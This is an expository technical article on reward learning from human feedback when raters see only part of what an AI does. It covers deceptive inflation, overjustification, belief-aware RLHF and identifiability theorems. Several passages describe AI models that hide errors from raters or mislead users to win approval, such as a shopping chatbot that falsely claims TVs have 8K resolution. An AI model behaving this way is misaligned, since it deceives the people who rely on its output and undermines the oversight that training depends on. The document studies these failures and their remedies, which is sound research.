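A policy's average errors are taken over the trajectories it produces. A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with a reference policy, if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better to the rater. This definition doesn't require the assistant to intend to deceive anyone. When the assistant hides errors, half of its attempts look worth −2 but are worth −5, so its average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with 0 for the open policy.

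A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower than the reference policy's. In the second CUDA case, the rater undervalues stopping by 5.4. The open attempt removes this error but lowers the true return from 1 to −2.5. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting telling their supervisor about last week's work. The supervisor is better informed, but the hour would have been better spent planning what to do next.

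The paper's main theorem about ordinary RLHF compares the policy RLHF chooses, which is the one that looks best to the rater, with the policy that is truly best. It assumes that a given trajectory always looks the same to the rater, that the chosen policy is not truly optimal, and that RLHF would not choose the truly optimal policy. Under these assumptions, the chosen policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, compared with the optimal one.

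The proof is short. Let J(π) be the average true return of policy π and J_obs(π) its average return as it looks to the rater. For any trajectory, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error is simply G_obs − G, so on average

$$\bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Moving from the optimal policy to the one RLHF chooses raises J_obs and lowers J, so the right-hand side increases. The left-hand side must increase too, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. In the first CUDA case, the right-hand side goes from 3.5 − 3.5 = 0 to 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, entirely because overestimation rises. In the second, it goes from −4.4 − 1 = −5.4 to 0, entirely because underestimation falls.

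The theorem classifies failures but doesn't show how common or severe they are. In the first CUDA case, ordinary RLHF learns the right policy if the rater is suspicious enough. The theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons and a Boltzmann-rational rater. Lang and colleagues think these assumptions favour RLHF, since they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

It would also be a mistake to judge a policy only by whether it misleads people, because raters' errors don't show whether a better policy is available. In another of the paper's examples, raters overestimate a policy that is in fact the best available. In a different one, RLHF settles on a policy that raters underestimate, but a much better one exists.

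### Putting the belief into the likelihood

The correction is to keep the raters' choices and change the formula that interprets them. The developer starts with a candidate reward function and adds up its rewards to get the return of each trajectory. She uses B to average these returns over what the rater might believe happened, and the Boltzmann formula to predict how often the rater would choose each option. She then adjusts the reward function until the predictions match the choices. In symbols, the training process minimizes

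$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log P_{\theta}(\text{choice}_k)$$

where N is the number of comparisons, θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the reward function, and P_θ is the choice formula with B · G_θ in it. This is the loss that Christiano and colleagues used for RLHF, except for the B. The developer also has to know β, and what the rater saw in each comparison.

In the first CUDA case, ordinary RLHF gives a hidden failure a score of −2, because that is how good the log looks to the rater. The belief-aware version treats −2 as the average of the returns from stopping and from a hidden failure, because a rater who sees the log believes each is equally likely. If the developer also knows that stopping is worth 1, she can solve −2 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × G for G, the return from a hidden failure, and get the correct value of −5.

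Without some other way to learn what stopping is worth, she would have one equation and two unknowns. Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can remain even with unlimited feedback and the correct B, so knowing the rater's beliefs is not always enough. In one of their examples, a return function that fits all the feedback leads to a policy even worse than the one from ordinary RLHF.

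### Four tests with a simulated rater

Lang and colleagues tried both versions on two small tasks. One is the CUDA task, and in the other the assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default the log mentions NumPy only if the installation fails, so a log that doesn't mention it could mean that NumPy is installed or that the assistant never tried. The assistant can turn on detailed logging to prove that it succeeded, but the rater dislikes the long log.

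Compared with stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5, a success with a long log is worth 4 and a failure is worth −1. If half the attempts succeed, installing quietly is worth 2 on average and installing with a long log is worth 1.5. A rater who sees nothing about NumPy and is 90% sure it is installed values the silence at 4.5, so the assistant does best by not installing NumPy. A rater who is only 10% sure values the silence at 0.5, so the assistant does best by producing the long log.

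The rater was simulated with a formula. Both versions received 28 pairs of trajectories and the exact probability that the simulated rater would choose each trajectory. Each version fitted a reward to every state, and a standard algorithm then found the best policy for those rewards. The researchers repeated the training ten times for each setting and got the same policy every time.

| Task | Chance of success | What the rater believes when the log doesn't mention the second package | Best policy | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF |
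|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% that the assistant hid a failure | Install openly | Install with errors hidden | Install with errors hidden |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% that the assistant hid a failure | Stop after the drivers | Install openly | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% that NumPy is installed | Install quietly | Stop after Python | Install quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% that NumPy is installed | Install quietly | Install with a long log | Install quietly |

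Ordinary RLHF found the wrong policy in all four cases, and the belief-aware version found the right one in three. It failed in the first case because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. The rater's feedback therefore depends only on the average value of the two kinds of success. If the rater thinks both are equally likely, returns of 10 for a success where an error would have been shown and 12 for one where it would have been hidden fit the feedback as well as the true return of 11 for each. With those wrong returns, installing openly seems to be worth 3 and hiding errors 3.5, so the assistant hides errors again.

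The feedback left the same gap in the second CUDA case, where Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result to luck. Repeating the training could not have revealed the role of luck, since all ten runs gave the same result. The NumPy results are better evidence for the method because the feedback and the correct B determine every return in that task.

The researchers also varied the rater's beliefs and the penalties to see when ordinary RLHF would switch from one policy to another. In the CUDA task, it switched exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy task, the predictions were wrong in only four settings. The account of how ordinary RLHF fails therefore holds up well in these tasks, although they are very small.

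The main limitation is that the researchers supplied the belief model, B. They wrote it into the simulated rater and gave the same B to the belief-aware version, along with choice probabilities that real data could only approximate. The experiment therefore shows that the correction can work when B is right, but does not test whether anyone could obtain B for a real person. B can differ between raters. Even for a perfectly rational rater, the developer would need to know what behaviour the rater expected from the system before seeing the log.

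The paper suggests learning B from data instead, and proves that if the feedback would determine the returns given the correct B, a small enough error in B causes only a small error in the returns. It also points out that nobody has beliefs about every detail of a complex computer system, which is why Lang and Forré later replaced beliefs about whole trajectories with beliefs about features.

The developer may not see everything either. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learning system that has to infer the hidden state of the world from incomplete observations, using a partly inaccurate model. The paper proves an upper bound on the resulting error in the reward function. One part of the bound shrinks as people provide more comparisons, but another depends on the accuracy of the world model and can't be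 removed by adding comparisons. The paper's experiments also use synthetic data.

### Evidence from people and language models

No published study appears to have tested the belief-aware correction with human raters or on a language model. Researchers have tested whether RLHF makes language models look better than they are, and have tried a different remedy.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares two training rewards, an imperfect one and one that tracked whether the answer was correct. People judged the resulting answers to a sample of 160 questions. Training on correctness made the model right more often, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. The imperfect reward raised approval much more, and people also accepted wrong answers more often. In the question-answering task, people were often unsure about the answers of the model trained on correctness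 because its explanations weren't convincing. Raters can thus both overestimate wrong answers and underestimate right ones, as in the CUDA example. But the study did not model what the raters believed.

Raters also have beliefs about what will happen next, which B leaves out. To account for these beliefs, *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a choice formula in which people comparing two short clips judge each one by what it shows plus the rewards they expect to follow. For instance, someone might prefer a clip of a car in a slow lane because they expect the car in the other clip to crash.

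Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, show that expectations of this kind can cause problems in RLHF. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see the products' features. A language model played the shoppers, decided what to buy and rated the advice. When it rated the advice straight after the conversation, training raised the ratings but made the purchases worse. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

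In the proposed remedy, *hindsight simulation*, a language model simulates what happens after the purchase, and the rater sees the result before giving a rating. Even if the simulation is imperfect, training gives the chatbot no incentive to mislead the shopper, as long as the simulation's errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, who had to buy products that met given requirements. Each person rated the chatbot twice, before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

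| | Ratings straight after the conversation | Ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average first rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two chatbots were almost the same, but the value of the decisions differed greatly (p = 4 × 10⁻⁸). A developer who saw only those ratings would have had no warning of this difference. The researchers chose the requirements, so they knew what each person was supposed to want. However, the chatbots were small models, their replies to the human shoppers were written in advance, and language models supplied all the ratings used in training.

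Liang and colleagues removed the shoppers' false beliefs before asking for a rating, whereas Lang and colleagues would leave the beliefs alone and correct for them afterwards. To make that correction, a developer would need to know how much each of the chatbot's claims had raised the shopper's confidence that the television had 8K resolution. Telling the shopper what the television can do is easier when someone can check or simulate the outcome. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for longer and more complicated processes, where the consequences of advice are harder to trace.

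## If a person's beliefs are known, do their judgements fix their values?

When a person's beliefs are known, their judgements sometimes fix their values. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater whose exact beliefs they supplied. The rater's feedback determined every return in the NumPy task but not in the CUDA task. Lang and Forré work out when feedback is enough. The person has to notice each kind of thing that matters to them at least some of the time, and in combinations varied enough for a developer to tell those things apart, but they can still misjudge some cases.

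### From trajectories to features

The belief table B has a column for every trajectory. If an assistant chooses one of ten commands at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and the rater would need a probability for each.

B also cannot represent a reader who sees every line of a proof but can't tell whether it works. That reader knows which proof they read but misjudges one of its features.

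A belief model, as Lang and Forré define it, therefore has four parts:

- The *feature set* Ω lists the properties that bear on how much the person values a trajectory.
- The *ontology* Λ is a table of the true strength of each feature in each trajectory.
- The *feature belief function* E is a table of the strength that the person perceives for each feature after each observation.
- The *space of valid reward objects* V contains every way of assigning values to the features that the developer has not ruled out in advance.

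A *reward object* R gives each feature one number, which is how much the person values each unit of its strength. The return of a trajectory τ is the sum of its true feature strengths times these values. The score that the person gives an observation o is the same sum with the strengths they perceive:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \Lambda(\tau,\omega)\,R(\omega) \qquad\qquad G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} E(o,\omega)\,R(\omega)$$

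In short, G = ΛR and G_O = ER. Suppose grasping is the only feature in the robot-hand case and raters value it at 10. When the hand is merely in front of the object, the true strength of grasping is 0 but raters perceive it as 1, so the behaviour is worth 0 but they score it at 10.

Knowing a "belief model" in this sense requires knowing a good deal more than the person's beliefs. Only the feature set and E describe the person's view of things. Λ describes the world, and V describes what the developer already assumes about the person's values.

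### Alice and the four stories

Lang and Forré illustrate the inference with a developer who wants to create stories for a child called Alice. The developer knows that children care about exactly four features of a story. Alice scores four stories, and the table shows how strongly she perceives each feature in each story.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
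|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If r, n, s and m are the values Alice places on the four features, in the order of the columns, her scores give four equations:

$$r+m=-3 \qquad n+m=1 \qquad s+m=0 \qquad 3n+2m=4$$

The second equation gives n = 1 − m. Substituting this into the fourth gives 3 − m = 4, so m = −1, and the rest follow. Her values are (−2, 2, 1, −1), so she likes scariness and especially non-linear storytelling, and dislikes moral lessons and especially rule-breaking. The developer can now predict her reaction to stories she has never heard. For example, a scary, non-linear story, with both features at strength 1 and no moral or rule-breaking, would be worth 3 to her.

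Suppose Alice had never heard story 3. The other three scores still determine r, n and m, but none of those stories is scary, so s could be anything. Prior knowledge about values can determine s. In the paper's version, the developer knows that a child who likes scariness dislikes moral lessons to exactly the same degree, and vice versa. V then contains only reward objects with s = −m, and since m is −1, s must be 1.

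This works only if the assumption is true. A child with s = 5 and Alice's other values would give the same three scores, and the developer would still infer s = 1. V also has to be a *vector subspace*, so adding two permitted reward objects, or multiplying one by any number, must give another permitted one. The rule s = −m meets this condition, but "nobody likes a security flaw" does not, because multiplying a dislike by −1 turns it into a liking. V therefore cannot express some of our safest knowledge about what people want. Lang and Forré suggest using further knowledge of human values to choose among the remaining return functions, but leave the method to future work.

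### What the scores leave open

The missing story is a simple example of ambiguity. A belief model's ambiguity is the set of differences between return functions that fit the same feedback equally well. A short argument gives this set for any belief model.

Let R be the person's true reward object, let R′ be another one in V that predicts the same scores, and let D = R′ − R. Since ER′ = ER, we have ED = 0, so D is a change in values that alters no score. The set of all such changes is the *kernel* of E, written ker E. D is also in V, because V is a subspace. The two return functions differ by ΛR′ − ΛR = ΛD.

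The argument also runs the other way. Take any D that is in both ker E and V. Then R + D is in V, it predicts the same scores as R, and its returns differ from the true ones by ΛD. The ambiguity is therefore exactly

$$\mathrm{Amb} = \Lambda(\ker E \cap V)$$

The developer considers every change to the person's values that would leave all their scores the same and that she cannot rule out in advance. She then works out how each change would affect the true returns.

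R does not appear in this formula, so the ambiguity depends on what the person perceives and what the developer has already assumed, but not on what the person wants. A developer with a belief model can therefore work out, before collecting any feedback, which values it will leave open. In the example, before Alice has scored anything, the developer would know that a scary story is needed.

Λ is in the formula because some gaps in the developer's knowledge do no harm. If two features always occur together at equal strength, the developer only needs to know the sum of their values. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) take this idea further in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treating both the data and the eventual use of a reward function as things computed from it. The data are sufficient for the use if any two reward functions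 that produce the same data also produce the same result. For example, a developer who only has to choose between two stories that aren't scary can do so without knowing s, so that decision doesn't require zero ambiguity.

The earlier result of Lang and colleagues is a special case. There the features are the individual states, and a state's strength in a trajectory is the number of times it occurs, with later occurrences counting for less if there is a discount. If Γ is the table of these counts, then Λ = Γ. The rater perceives the count they expect given their beliefs, so E = BΓ. V contains every reward function, and the formula becomes

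$$\Gamma(\ker B\Gamma) = \ker B \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

Here ker B contains the changes to the returns that average out to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater observes. The *image* of Γ, im Γ, contains the return functions that result from adding up rewards for single states. The ambiguity consists of the changes in both sets.

In the first CUDA case, the true returns and the wrong returns that fitted the feedback differ by one such change. In the NumPy task, B also leaves one kind of change that no feedback could detect, but no set of rewards for single states can produce it, so the ambiguity is zero. The NumPy result therefore depends on assuming that the value of a sequence is the sum of the rewards for its states. If a rater valued whole sequences in some other way, like the person who wants a varied week of lunches, the same feedback could leave some ambiguity.

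### When nothing is left open

Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if its ambiguity is zero. Their theorem gives a condition that guarantees this. For every trajectory τ, there must be weights Z(τ, o), which may be negative, such that for every feature ω

$$\Lambda(\tau,\omega) = \sum_{o} Z(\tau,o)\,E(o,\omega)$$

That is, the features people perceive must span the features that can occur. If we multiply both sides by the value of each feature and add up the results, we get

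$$G(\tau) = \sum_{o} Z(\tau,o)\,G_O(o)$$

So the return of an unjudged trajectory is a weighted sum of scores that people have already given. When V allows every reward object, the condition is both necessary and sufficient for a model to be complete. When V is smaller, a model can be complete without meeting the condition, as when the rule s = −m replaced story 3.

The scary, non-linear story has strengths (0, 1, 1, 0), which equal −5 times those of story 2, plus those of story 3, plus 2 times those of story 4. The same combination of Alice's scores is −5 × 1 + 0 + 2 × 4 = 3, as before. Because story 2 has a weight of −5, the prediction would have dropped from 3 to 2 if Alice had given that story a score of 1.2 instead of 1. Completeness guarantees the right answer from exact scores, but it doesn't limit how much a small error in a score can change the answer.

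Alice's scores can leave her values undetermined even if every feature appears in the stories. If every scary story she heard had an equally strong moral, and no other story had one, her scores would determine only s + m. The developer could not tell whether a scary story without a moral would please her.

However, the person's perceptions do not have to be accurate, or even reasonable. Lang and Forré define a separate property, *faithfulness*, which holds if any two reward objects that agree about every real trajectory also agree about every observation. Someone with sensible beliefs about the world should satisfy it. The completeness theorem doesn't require faithfulness, so it applies even to people with very strange beliefs, as long as the developer knows those beliefs.

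### The flaw that the rater missed

A second example from the same paper concerns computer code. The features are vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit), syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose the rater values them at −10, −2, 1 and 3, and scores four blocks of code according to these perceived strengths:

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
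|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Block 4 contains a vulnerability of strength 1, but the rater has missed it. The scores determine the values of syntax errors, simplicity and validity. But the rater sees no vulnerability in any of the blocks, so every value for vulnerabilities fits the scores equally well, including +10. A system trained on a return function with that value would put vulnerabilities into its code on purpose.

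Now the rater sees a fifth block with the same true features as block 4, and this time notices the flaw. The rater scores this block −10 + 3 = −7, which gives the developer the missing value. She can then value block 4 at −7 too, although the rater still thinks it is worth 3.

Ordinary RLHF would make worse use of the same five scores. It would treat blocks 4 and 5 as equivalent code that happened to score 3 and −7. A method that fitted the average would assign both a value of −2, which would make a vulnerability seem only half as bad as the rater thinks it is.

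It was enough for the rater to notice one flaw, and the developer could have arranged that. The theory doesn't require observations to come from the system's real behaviour, so she could write code with an obvious vulnerability and ask the rater to score it. This assumes that the rater would object to a subtle vulnerability as much as to an obvious one. The approach also fails for any flaw that the rater can't recognize in any form. Lang and Forré note that if a bad feature can occur, people must sometimes believe it is present, though not necessarily every time.

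### Sums and comparisons

These results assume that values are linear, meaning that twice as much scariness is always worth twice as much. But a child may enjoy a slightly scary story and hate a terrifying one, or accept a fright only if the story ends well. The developer could add features such as "terrifying" or "scary with a happy ending", but each introduces another unknown value and requires more varied stories. If she gave every story its own feature, she could represent any taste, but she couldn't use the score for one story to predict the score for another.

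A single number for each feature also does not distinguish a small problem from a small chance of a big one. Suppose one rater is sure that some code has a minor flaw, and another thinks it has a 10% chance of a flaw ten times as serious. If perceived strength is an expected value, it is the same for both raters, so the model predicts the same score from both if they have the same values. A cautious rater might well score the second case lower. Lang and Forré leave non-linear values to later work.

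They also assume that people give exact scores, while admitting that people may not know their own values well enough to do so. RLHF usually asks for comparisons instead, which at best reveal the scores up to an unknown constant c. When raters see whole trajectories, this constant is harmless, but here it can change the answer. Adding c to each of Alice's four scores and solving the equations again gives

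$$r=-2-c \qquad n=2-c \qquad s=1-c \qquad m=-1+2c$$

At c = 0 these are Alice's real values. At c = 2 they are −4, 0, −1 and 3, which would mean she loves moral lessons and dislikes scary stories. Both sets of values predict the same choices between the four stories, but they give different values for new ones. Alice really values the scary, non-linear story at 3 and a story with only a moral at −1, whereas c = 2 gives −1 for the first and 3 for the second.

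The problem arises because the perceived strengths add up to 2 in each of the first three stories and to 5 in the fourth. Lang and Forré call a model *balanced* if the perceived strengths have the same total for every observation, the true strengths have the same total for every trajectory, neither total is zero, and V allows all features to have equal value. If a balanced model is complete, adding a constant to every score only adds a constant to every return, so the best choice stays the same. Lang and colleagues' earlier model is balanced because the rater's probabilities always add up to 1 and all trajectories have the same length.

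More data can also solve the problem. Suppose Alice also compares the four stories with a fifth that has only a moral lesson, at strength 1. The gap between story 2 and the fifth story is n = 2, and the gap between stories 4 and 2 is 2n + m = 3, so m = −1, whatever the constant is. In this case, working out her values from comparisons takes just one more story than working them out from exact scores.

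### A model with one feature

A belief model with a single feature, "goodness", fits every person. The true strength of goodness in a trajectory is the trajectory's return, the strength the person perceives is the score they give, and the value of goodness is 1. The model is also complete unless the person scores everything at zero. It meets every mathematical requirement so far, but it is useless because a developer would already have to know the return function to write down Λ. Lang and Forré acknowledge this problem, that assuming we know someone's belief model can amount to assuming we know their values.

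They give two conditions for a useful model. The model should be easier to know than the return function, and the return function should be easy to work out from the model and the feedback. They describe these as philosophical assumptions, and their theorems hold whether or not a model meets the conditions. The "goodness" model fails the first condition but meets the second.

A developer can partly check the second condition by calculating the ambiguity of a small model, but she can't tell from this whether the model is right. Suppose she has only the first four blocks and wrongly thinks that the rater noticed the vulnerability in block 4. Her equations then have exactly one solution, in which the value of vulnerabilities is 0. Her model is complete and fits every score despite being wrong. With the correct belief model, she would have found that these blocks don't determine the value.

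Extra data can help the developer detect errors in the model. With four stories and four unknown values, the model would have fitted any scores, even if Alice had been scoring the stories by their length. With a fifth exact score, the developer can test the model's prediction that a story with only a moral lesson should get −1. If Alice gives it 2, something in the model is wrong, but the score alone won't show whether the developer misjudged what Alice perceived, left out a feature, or was wrong to add the values up.

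The first condition requires evidence from outside the feedback. This can be easy to get for a factual feature. The developer can ask the rater whether a block of code contains a vulnerability, without asking how much that matters, and the answer gives her evidence about E. But she also needs Λ, so someone has to know whether the vulnerability is really there. If no human can tell, she might ask an AI system. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee that the system reports what it believes. The system may instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would accept, even if their feedback during training was always correct. The proof does not show how often such training would fail in practice.

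For other features, even a reliable expert would not be enough. Suppose one of the features is "harmful", and a chatbot answers a question about someone's novel with blunt criticism. The developer sets the answer's true harmfulness at 1, while the rater, who has read every word, puts it at 0 and scores the answer highly. The model assumes that the rater overlooked the harm, and lowers the score to what the rater would have given had they noticed it. But the rater may simply think that honest criticism does a writer no harm. In that case the developer has recorded a disagreement about values as a false belief, and the method has replaced the rater's judgement of harm with the developer's.

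## How accurate must the model of a person's beliefs be?

A developer's belief model will always be partly wrong. How much this distorts the values she infers depends on what the person was judging.

Suppose a man holds a lottery ticket and thinks it will win a prize with probability p. A losing ticket is worth nothing to him. If he is indifferent between the ticket and a sure gain worth 1, then p times the value of the prize is 1, so the prize is worth 1/p. An observer who is slightly wrong about p gets these results:

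| His probability of winning | Her estimate of it | Real value of the prize | Value she infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 50 | 25 |
| 2% | 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 50% | 52% | 2 | 1.92 |
| 50% | 48% | 2 | 2.08 |

If an observer overestimates the chance a person thinks he has by two percentage points, the value she infers is halved if he thinks his chance is 2%, but falls by only about 4% if he thinks it is even. Underestimates can cause larger errors. If she took his 2% to be 0.1%, she would infer a value of 1,000 instead of 50, and if she took it to be zero, no value would explain his choice. A developer has the same problem when inferring how bad people think a rare accident would be from how they react to small risks of it.

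### Small errors in the belief table

Lang and colleagues prove a general result about such errors. In their model, B is the table of what the rater believes after each observation, G is the list of true returns, and the rater's scores are B · G. Suppose the developer uses a slightly wrong table, B + Δ. Perhaps no list of returns reproduces the scores exactly with this table, so she picks the list G̃ that comes closest. Then

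$$\|\tilde G - G\| \le \rho\,\|G\|\,Q(X,Y), \qquad Q(X,Y) = XY\,(12XY^2+1)$$

Here ρ is an upper limit on the size of the error Δ. B turns a change in returns into a change in scores. Y is the largest factor by which B can scale the size of the change, and 1/√X is the smallest, so X is large if some change in returns barely affects the scores. Both factors apply only to returns that are sums of rewards for single states.

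The theorem has three conditions. The correct B must leave no ambiguity, the developer must know the scores exactly (up to a constant, if she learns them from comparisons), and the error must be small enough:

$$\rho \le Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho \le -Y + \sqrt{Y^2 + \tfrac{1}{2X}}$$

For the lottery ticket, with the value of losing fixed at 0, B is the number p, so Y = p and X = 1/p². When p is 50% and the observer is wrong by two percentage points, the theorem guarantees that the error in her inferred value is at most 1.04, and the actual error is 0.08. When p is 2%, the theorem applies only to errors below about 0.45 of a percentage point, so it gives no guarantee if the observer thinks p is 4%.

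The result's numbers are therefore less useful than its implication that the error in the returns shrinks to zero as the error in B does. The same bound applies to the average return of any policy, so a system that picks the policy that looks best under G̃ loses at most twice the bound compared with the truly best policy.

X can be large even when no event is rare. Suppose an assistant either repairs a file, which the rater values at 10, or merely patches it, which the rater values at 0. After reading one log, the rater thinks a repair is 50% likely, and after reading another, 51% likely. The scores are 5 and 5.1. If the developer thinks the second belief was 49%, she has to solve

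$$0.50\,r + 0.50\,q = 5 \qquad\qquad 0.49\,r + 0.51\,q = 5.1$$

where r is the value of a repair and q the value of a patch. The solution is r = 0 and q = 10, so an error of two percentage points has reversed the rater's preference. The two logs tell the rater almost the same thing, so the developer has to infer a large difference in value from a tiny difference in belief.

She could avoid this by showing the rater a more informative log, but not by collecting more feedback on the two original logs. Suppose a third log makes the rater 90% sure of a repair, so the rater gives it a score of 9. If she uses this log with the first one and estimates the rater's confidence at 88% instead of 90%, she infers values of about 10.3 for a repair and −0.3 for a patch.

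### Covering the true belief model

Lang and colleagues' theorem assumes that the developer has the right kind of table and that only some of its numbers are wrong. She might also describe the world in terms the person doesn't use. Lang and Forré show that this can be harmless if her model *covers* the person's.

Their belief models have a feature set, a table Λ of true feature strengths, a table E of perceived strengths, and a space V of permitted values. Write M for the person's real belief model and M̂ for the developer's, with hats on its parts. M̂ covers M if, for every R in V, there is an R̂ in V̂ such that

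$$\hat\Lambda \hat R = \Lambda R \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat E \hat R = E R$$

Whatever the person might value, the developer's model can express both the returns and the scores that would result. It must use a single set of values for both, because the model is meant to link the scores to the returns.

Suppose the child Alice cares about only two features of a story, its scariness and its moral lessons. The developer has no measure of scariness, so she records monsters and darkness separately. If the scariness of every story is the strength of its monsters plus the strength of its darkness, both in fact and as Alice perceives it, the developer's model covers Alice's. The developer can give monsters and darkness each the same value that Alice gives scariness, and all the returns and scores will match.

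Lang and Forré prove that if M̂ covers M and is complete, meaning that it leaves no ambiguity, then every set of values in M̂ that fits the person's feedback gives the true return function. Covering alone doesn't guarantee this.

The proof starts with a set of values in M̂ that fits the feedback and gives the true returns, which exists because M̂ covers M. Any other set that fits the feedback differs from it by a change that alters no score. Because M̂ is complete, such a change also alters no return, so the other set gives the true returns too.

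Neither completeness nor coverage can replace the other. The developer who wrongly thought the rater had noticed a vulnerability had a complete model, but it didn't cover the rater's, because it couldn't assign that block of code both a good score and a bad return. If a model covers the rater's but isn't complete, the right answer is among those that fit the feedback, but the feedback isn't enough to identify it.

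### The price of a richer model

Lang and Forré also prove that a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers, so a developer who adds features to make covering more likely may increase the ambiguity.

Suppose Alice hears one story with monsters and darkness, each at strength 1, and another with only a moral, also at strength 1. She scores them 2 and −1. In her own terms, the first story has a scariness of 2, so scariness is worth 1 to her and morals are worth −1. The developer learns only that the values of monsters and darkness add up to 2. Values of 5 and −3 fit as well as 1 and 1, so the developer can't predict how Alice would score a story with monsters but no darkness. The developer needs Alice to score such a story, or some reason to assume that both features have the same value.

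At the extreme, a model with a separate feature for every trajectory and every observation would cover every possible person, but the scores would then give no information about the returns.

Lang and Forré give an example where prior knowledge removes the extra ambiguity. A hand moves around a two-by-two grid and can press a button. The rater watches from below, so the upper and lower squares look the same, and wants the hand to press when it is over the button, however the scene is oriented. A developer who gives every arrangement of hand and button its own feature has a covering model. But she could add 1 to the value of pressing in one arrangement and subtract 1 in its mirror image without changing any score, because the rater thinks the two are equally likely. If she assumes that rotated and mirrored scenes have the same value, her model still covers the rater's, and its ambiguity falls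 to zero.

Checking the definition of covering directly would mean comparing returns and scores for every possible set of values. Lang and Forré give a simpler test. Write λ(τ) for the list of true feature strengths in trajectory τ and ε(o) for the list of strengths that the person perceives in observation o. M̂ covers M if there is a linear translation Ψ from the developer's features to the person's that works for both lists:

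$$\Psi\,\hat\lambda(\tau) = \lambda(\tau) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Psi\,\hat\varepsilon(o) = \varepsilon(o)$$

In Alice's case, Ψ adds monsters and darkness together and leaves morals unchanged. If V permits every set of values, one model covers another exactly when such a translation exists. If V is smaller, a model may cover another even when no such translation exists. The result is attractive because the developer doesn't have to know Ψ. Lang and Forré hope that the internal features of a large AI model might be rich enough for a suitable Ψ to exist.

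The second equation is harder to satisfy, because the developer's model has to reproduce the person's mistakes. Suppose a story contains a monster disguised as a polite stranger, and Alice doesn't see through the disguise. The developer must record a perceived strength of 0 for monsters, although the true strength is 1. If the developer records 1, she will take Alice's calm reaction as evidence that monsters don't excite Alice.

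Linearity is also a restriction. If Alice is scared only by monsters in the dark, no weighted sum of monsters and darkness gives the scariness, so the developer would need a feature for the combination. The theorem also requires the model to cover the true one exactly. Lang and Forré leave models that almost do so to future work.

### When a nearly correct model of behaviour fails

False beliefs are one of many reasons why people behave differently from what a model predicts. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much such differences matter in general. They represent the person's values as a list of numbers θ. A learner observes the person's actions and picks the θ̃ that makes them most likely under its model. Hong et al. measure the model's error by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the person's real choice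 probabilities and the assumed ones, which is zero when the two are identical.

The first result is that a tiny error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred values when actions can vary continuously. Even if the person differed from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation and for every set of values, the squared error in the inferred values could exceed half of the largest possible squared error. This could happen even if the learner saw only the person's most likely actions.

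In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ describes whether the person prefers low or high numbers. The learner assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational. This is nearly right, but if θ is below 0.001, the person is also about a billion times more likely than the learner thinks to pick a number extremely close to one particular value. The range around this value can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes. If the value is near 1 and the learner sees the person pick a number in that range, it infers that the person likes high numbers, but anyone who knew about this tendency would infer the opposite.

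Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to occur at exactly the actions that the learner happens to see. Their second result rules these cases out by assuming that behaviour depends smoothly on values. The logarithm of the probability of each action, as a function of θ, must curve downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

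where θ* is the person's true values and D is the divergence averaged over the situations that the person actually encounters. Hong and colleagues describe the bound as linear, but it is linear in the *squared* error. A developer who cuts D to a hundredth of what it was is guaranteed only a tenfold reduction in the limit on the error itself.

In the lottery ticket example, if the man chooses between the ticket and the sure gain by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, c is at most p²/4. The factor 2/c is then at least 32 when he thinks he has an even chance of winning, and at least 20,000 when he thinks he has a 2% chance. In the second case, his choices depend so little on the value of the prize that a small error in the model could account for them.

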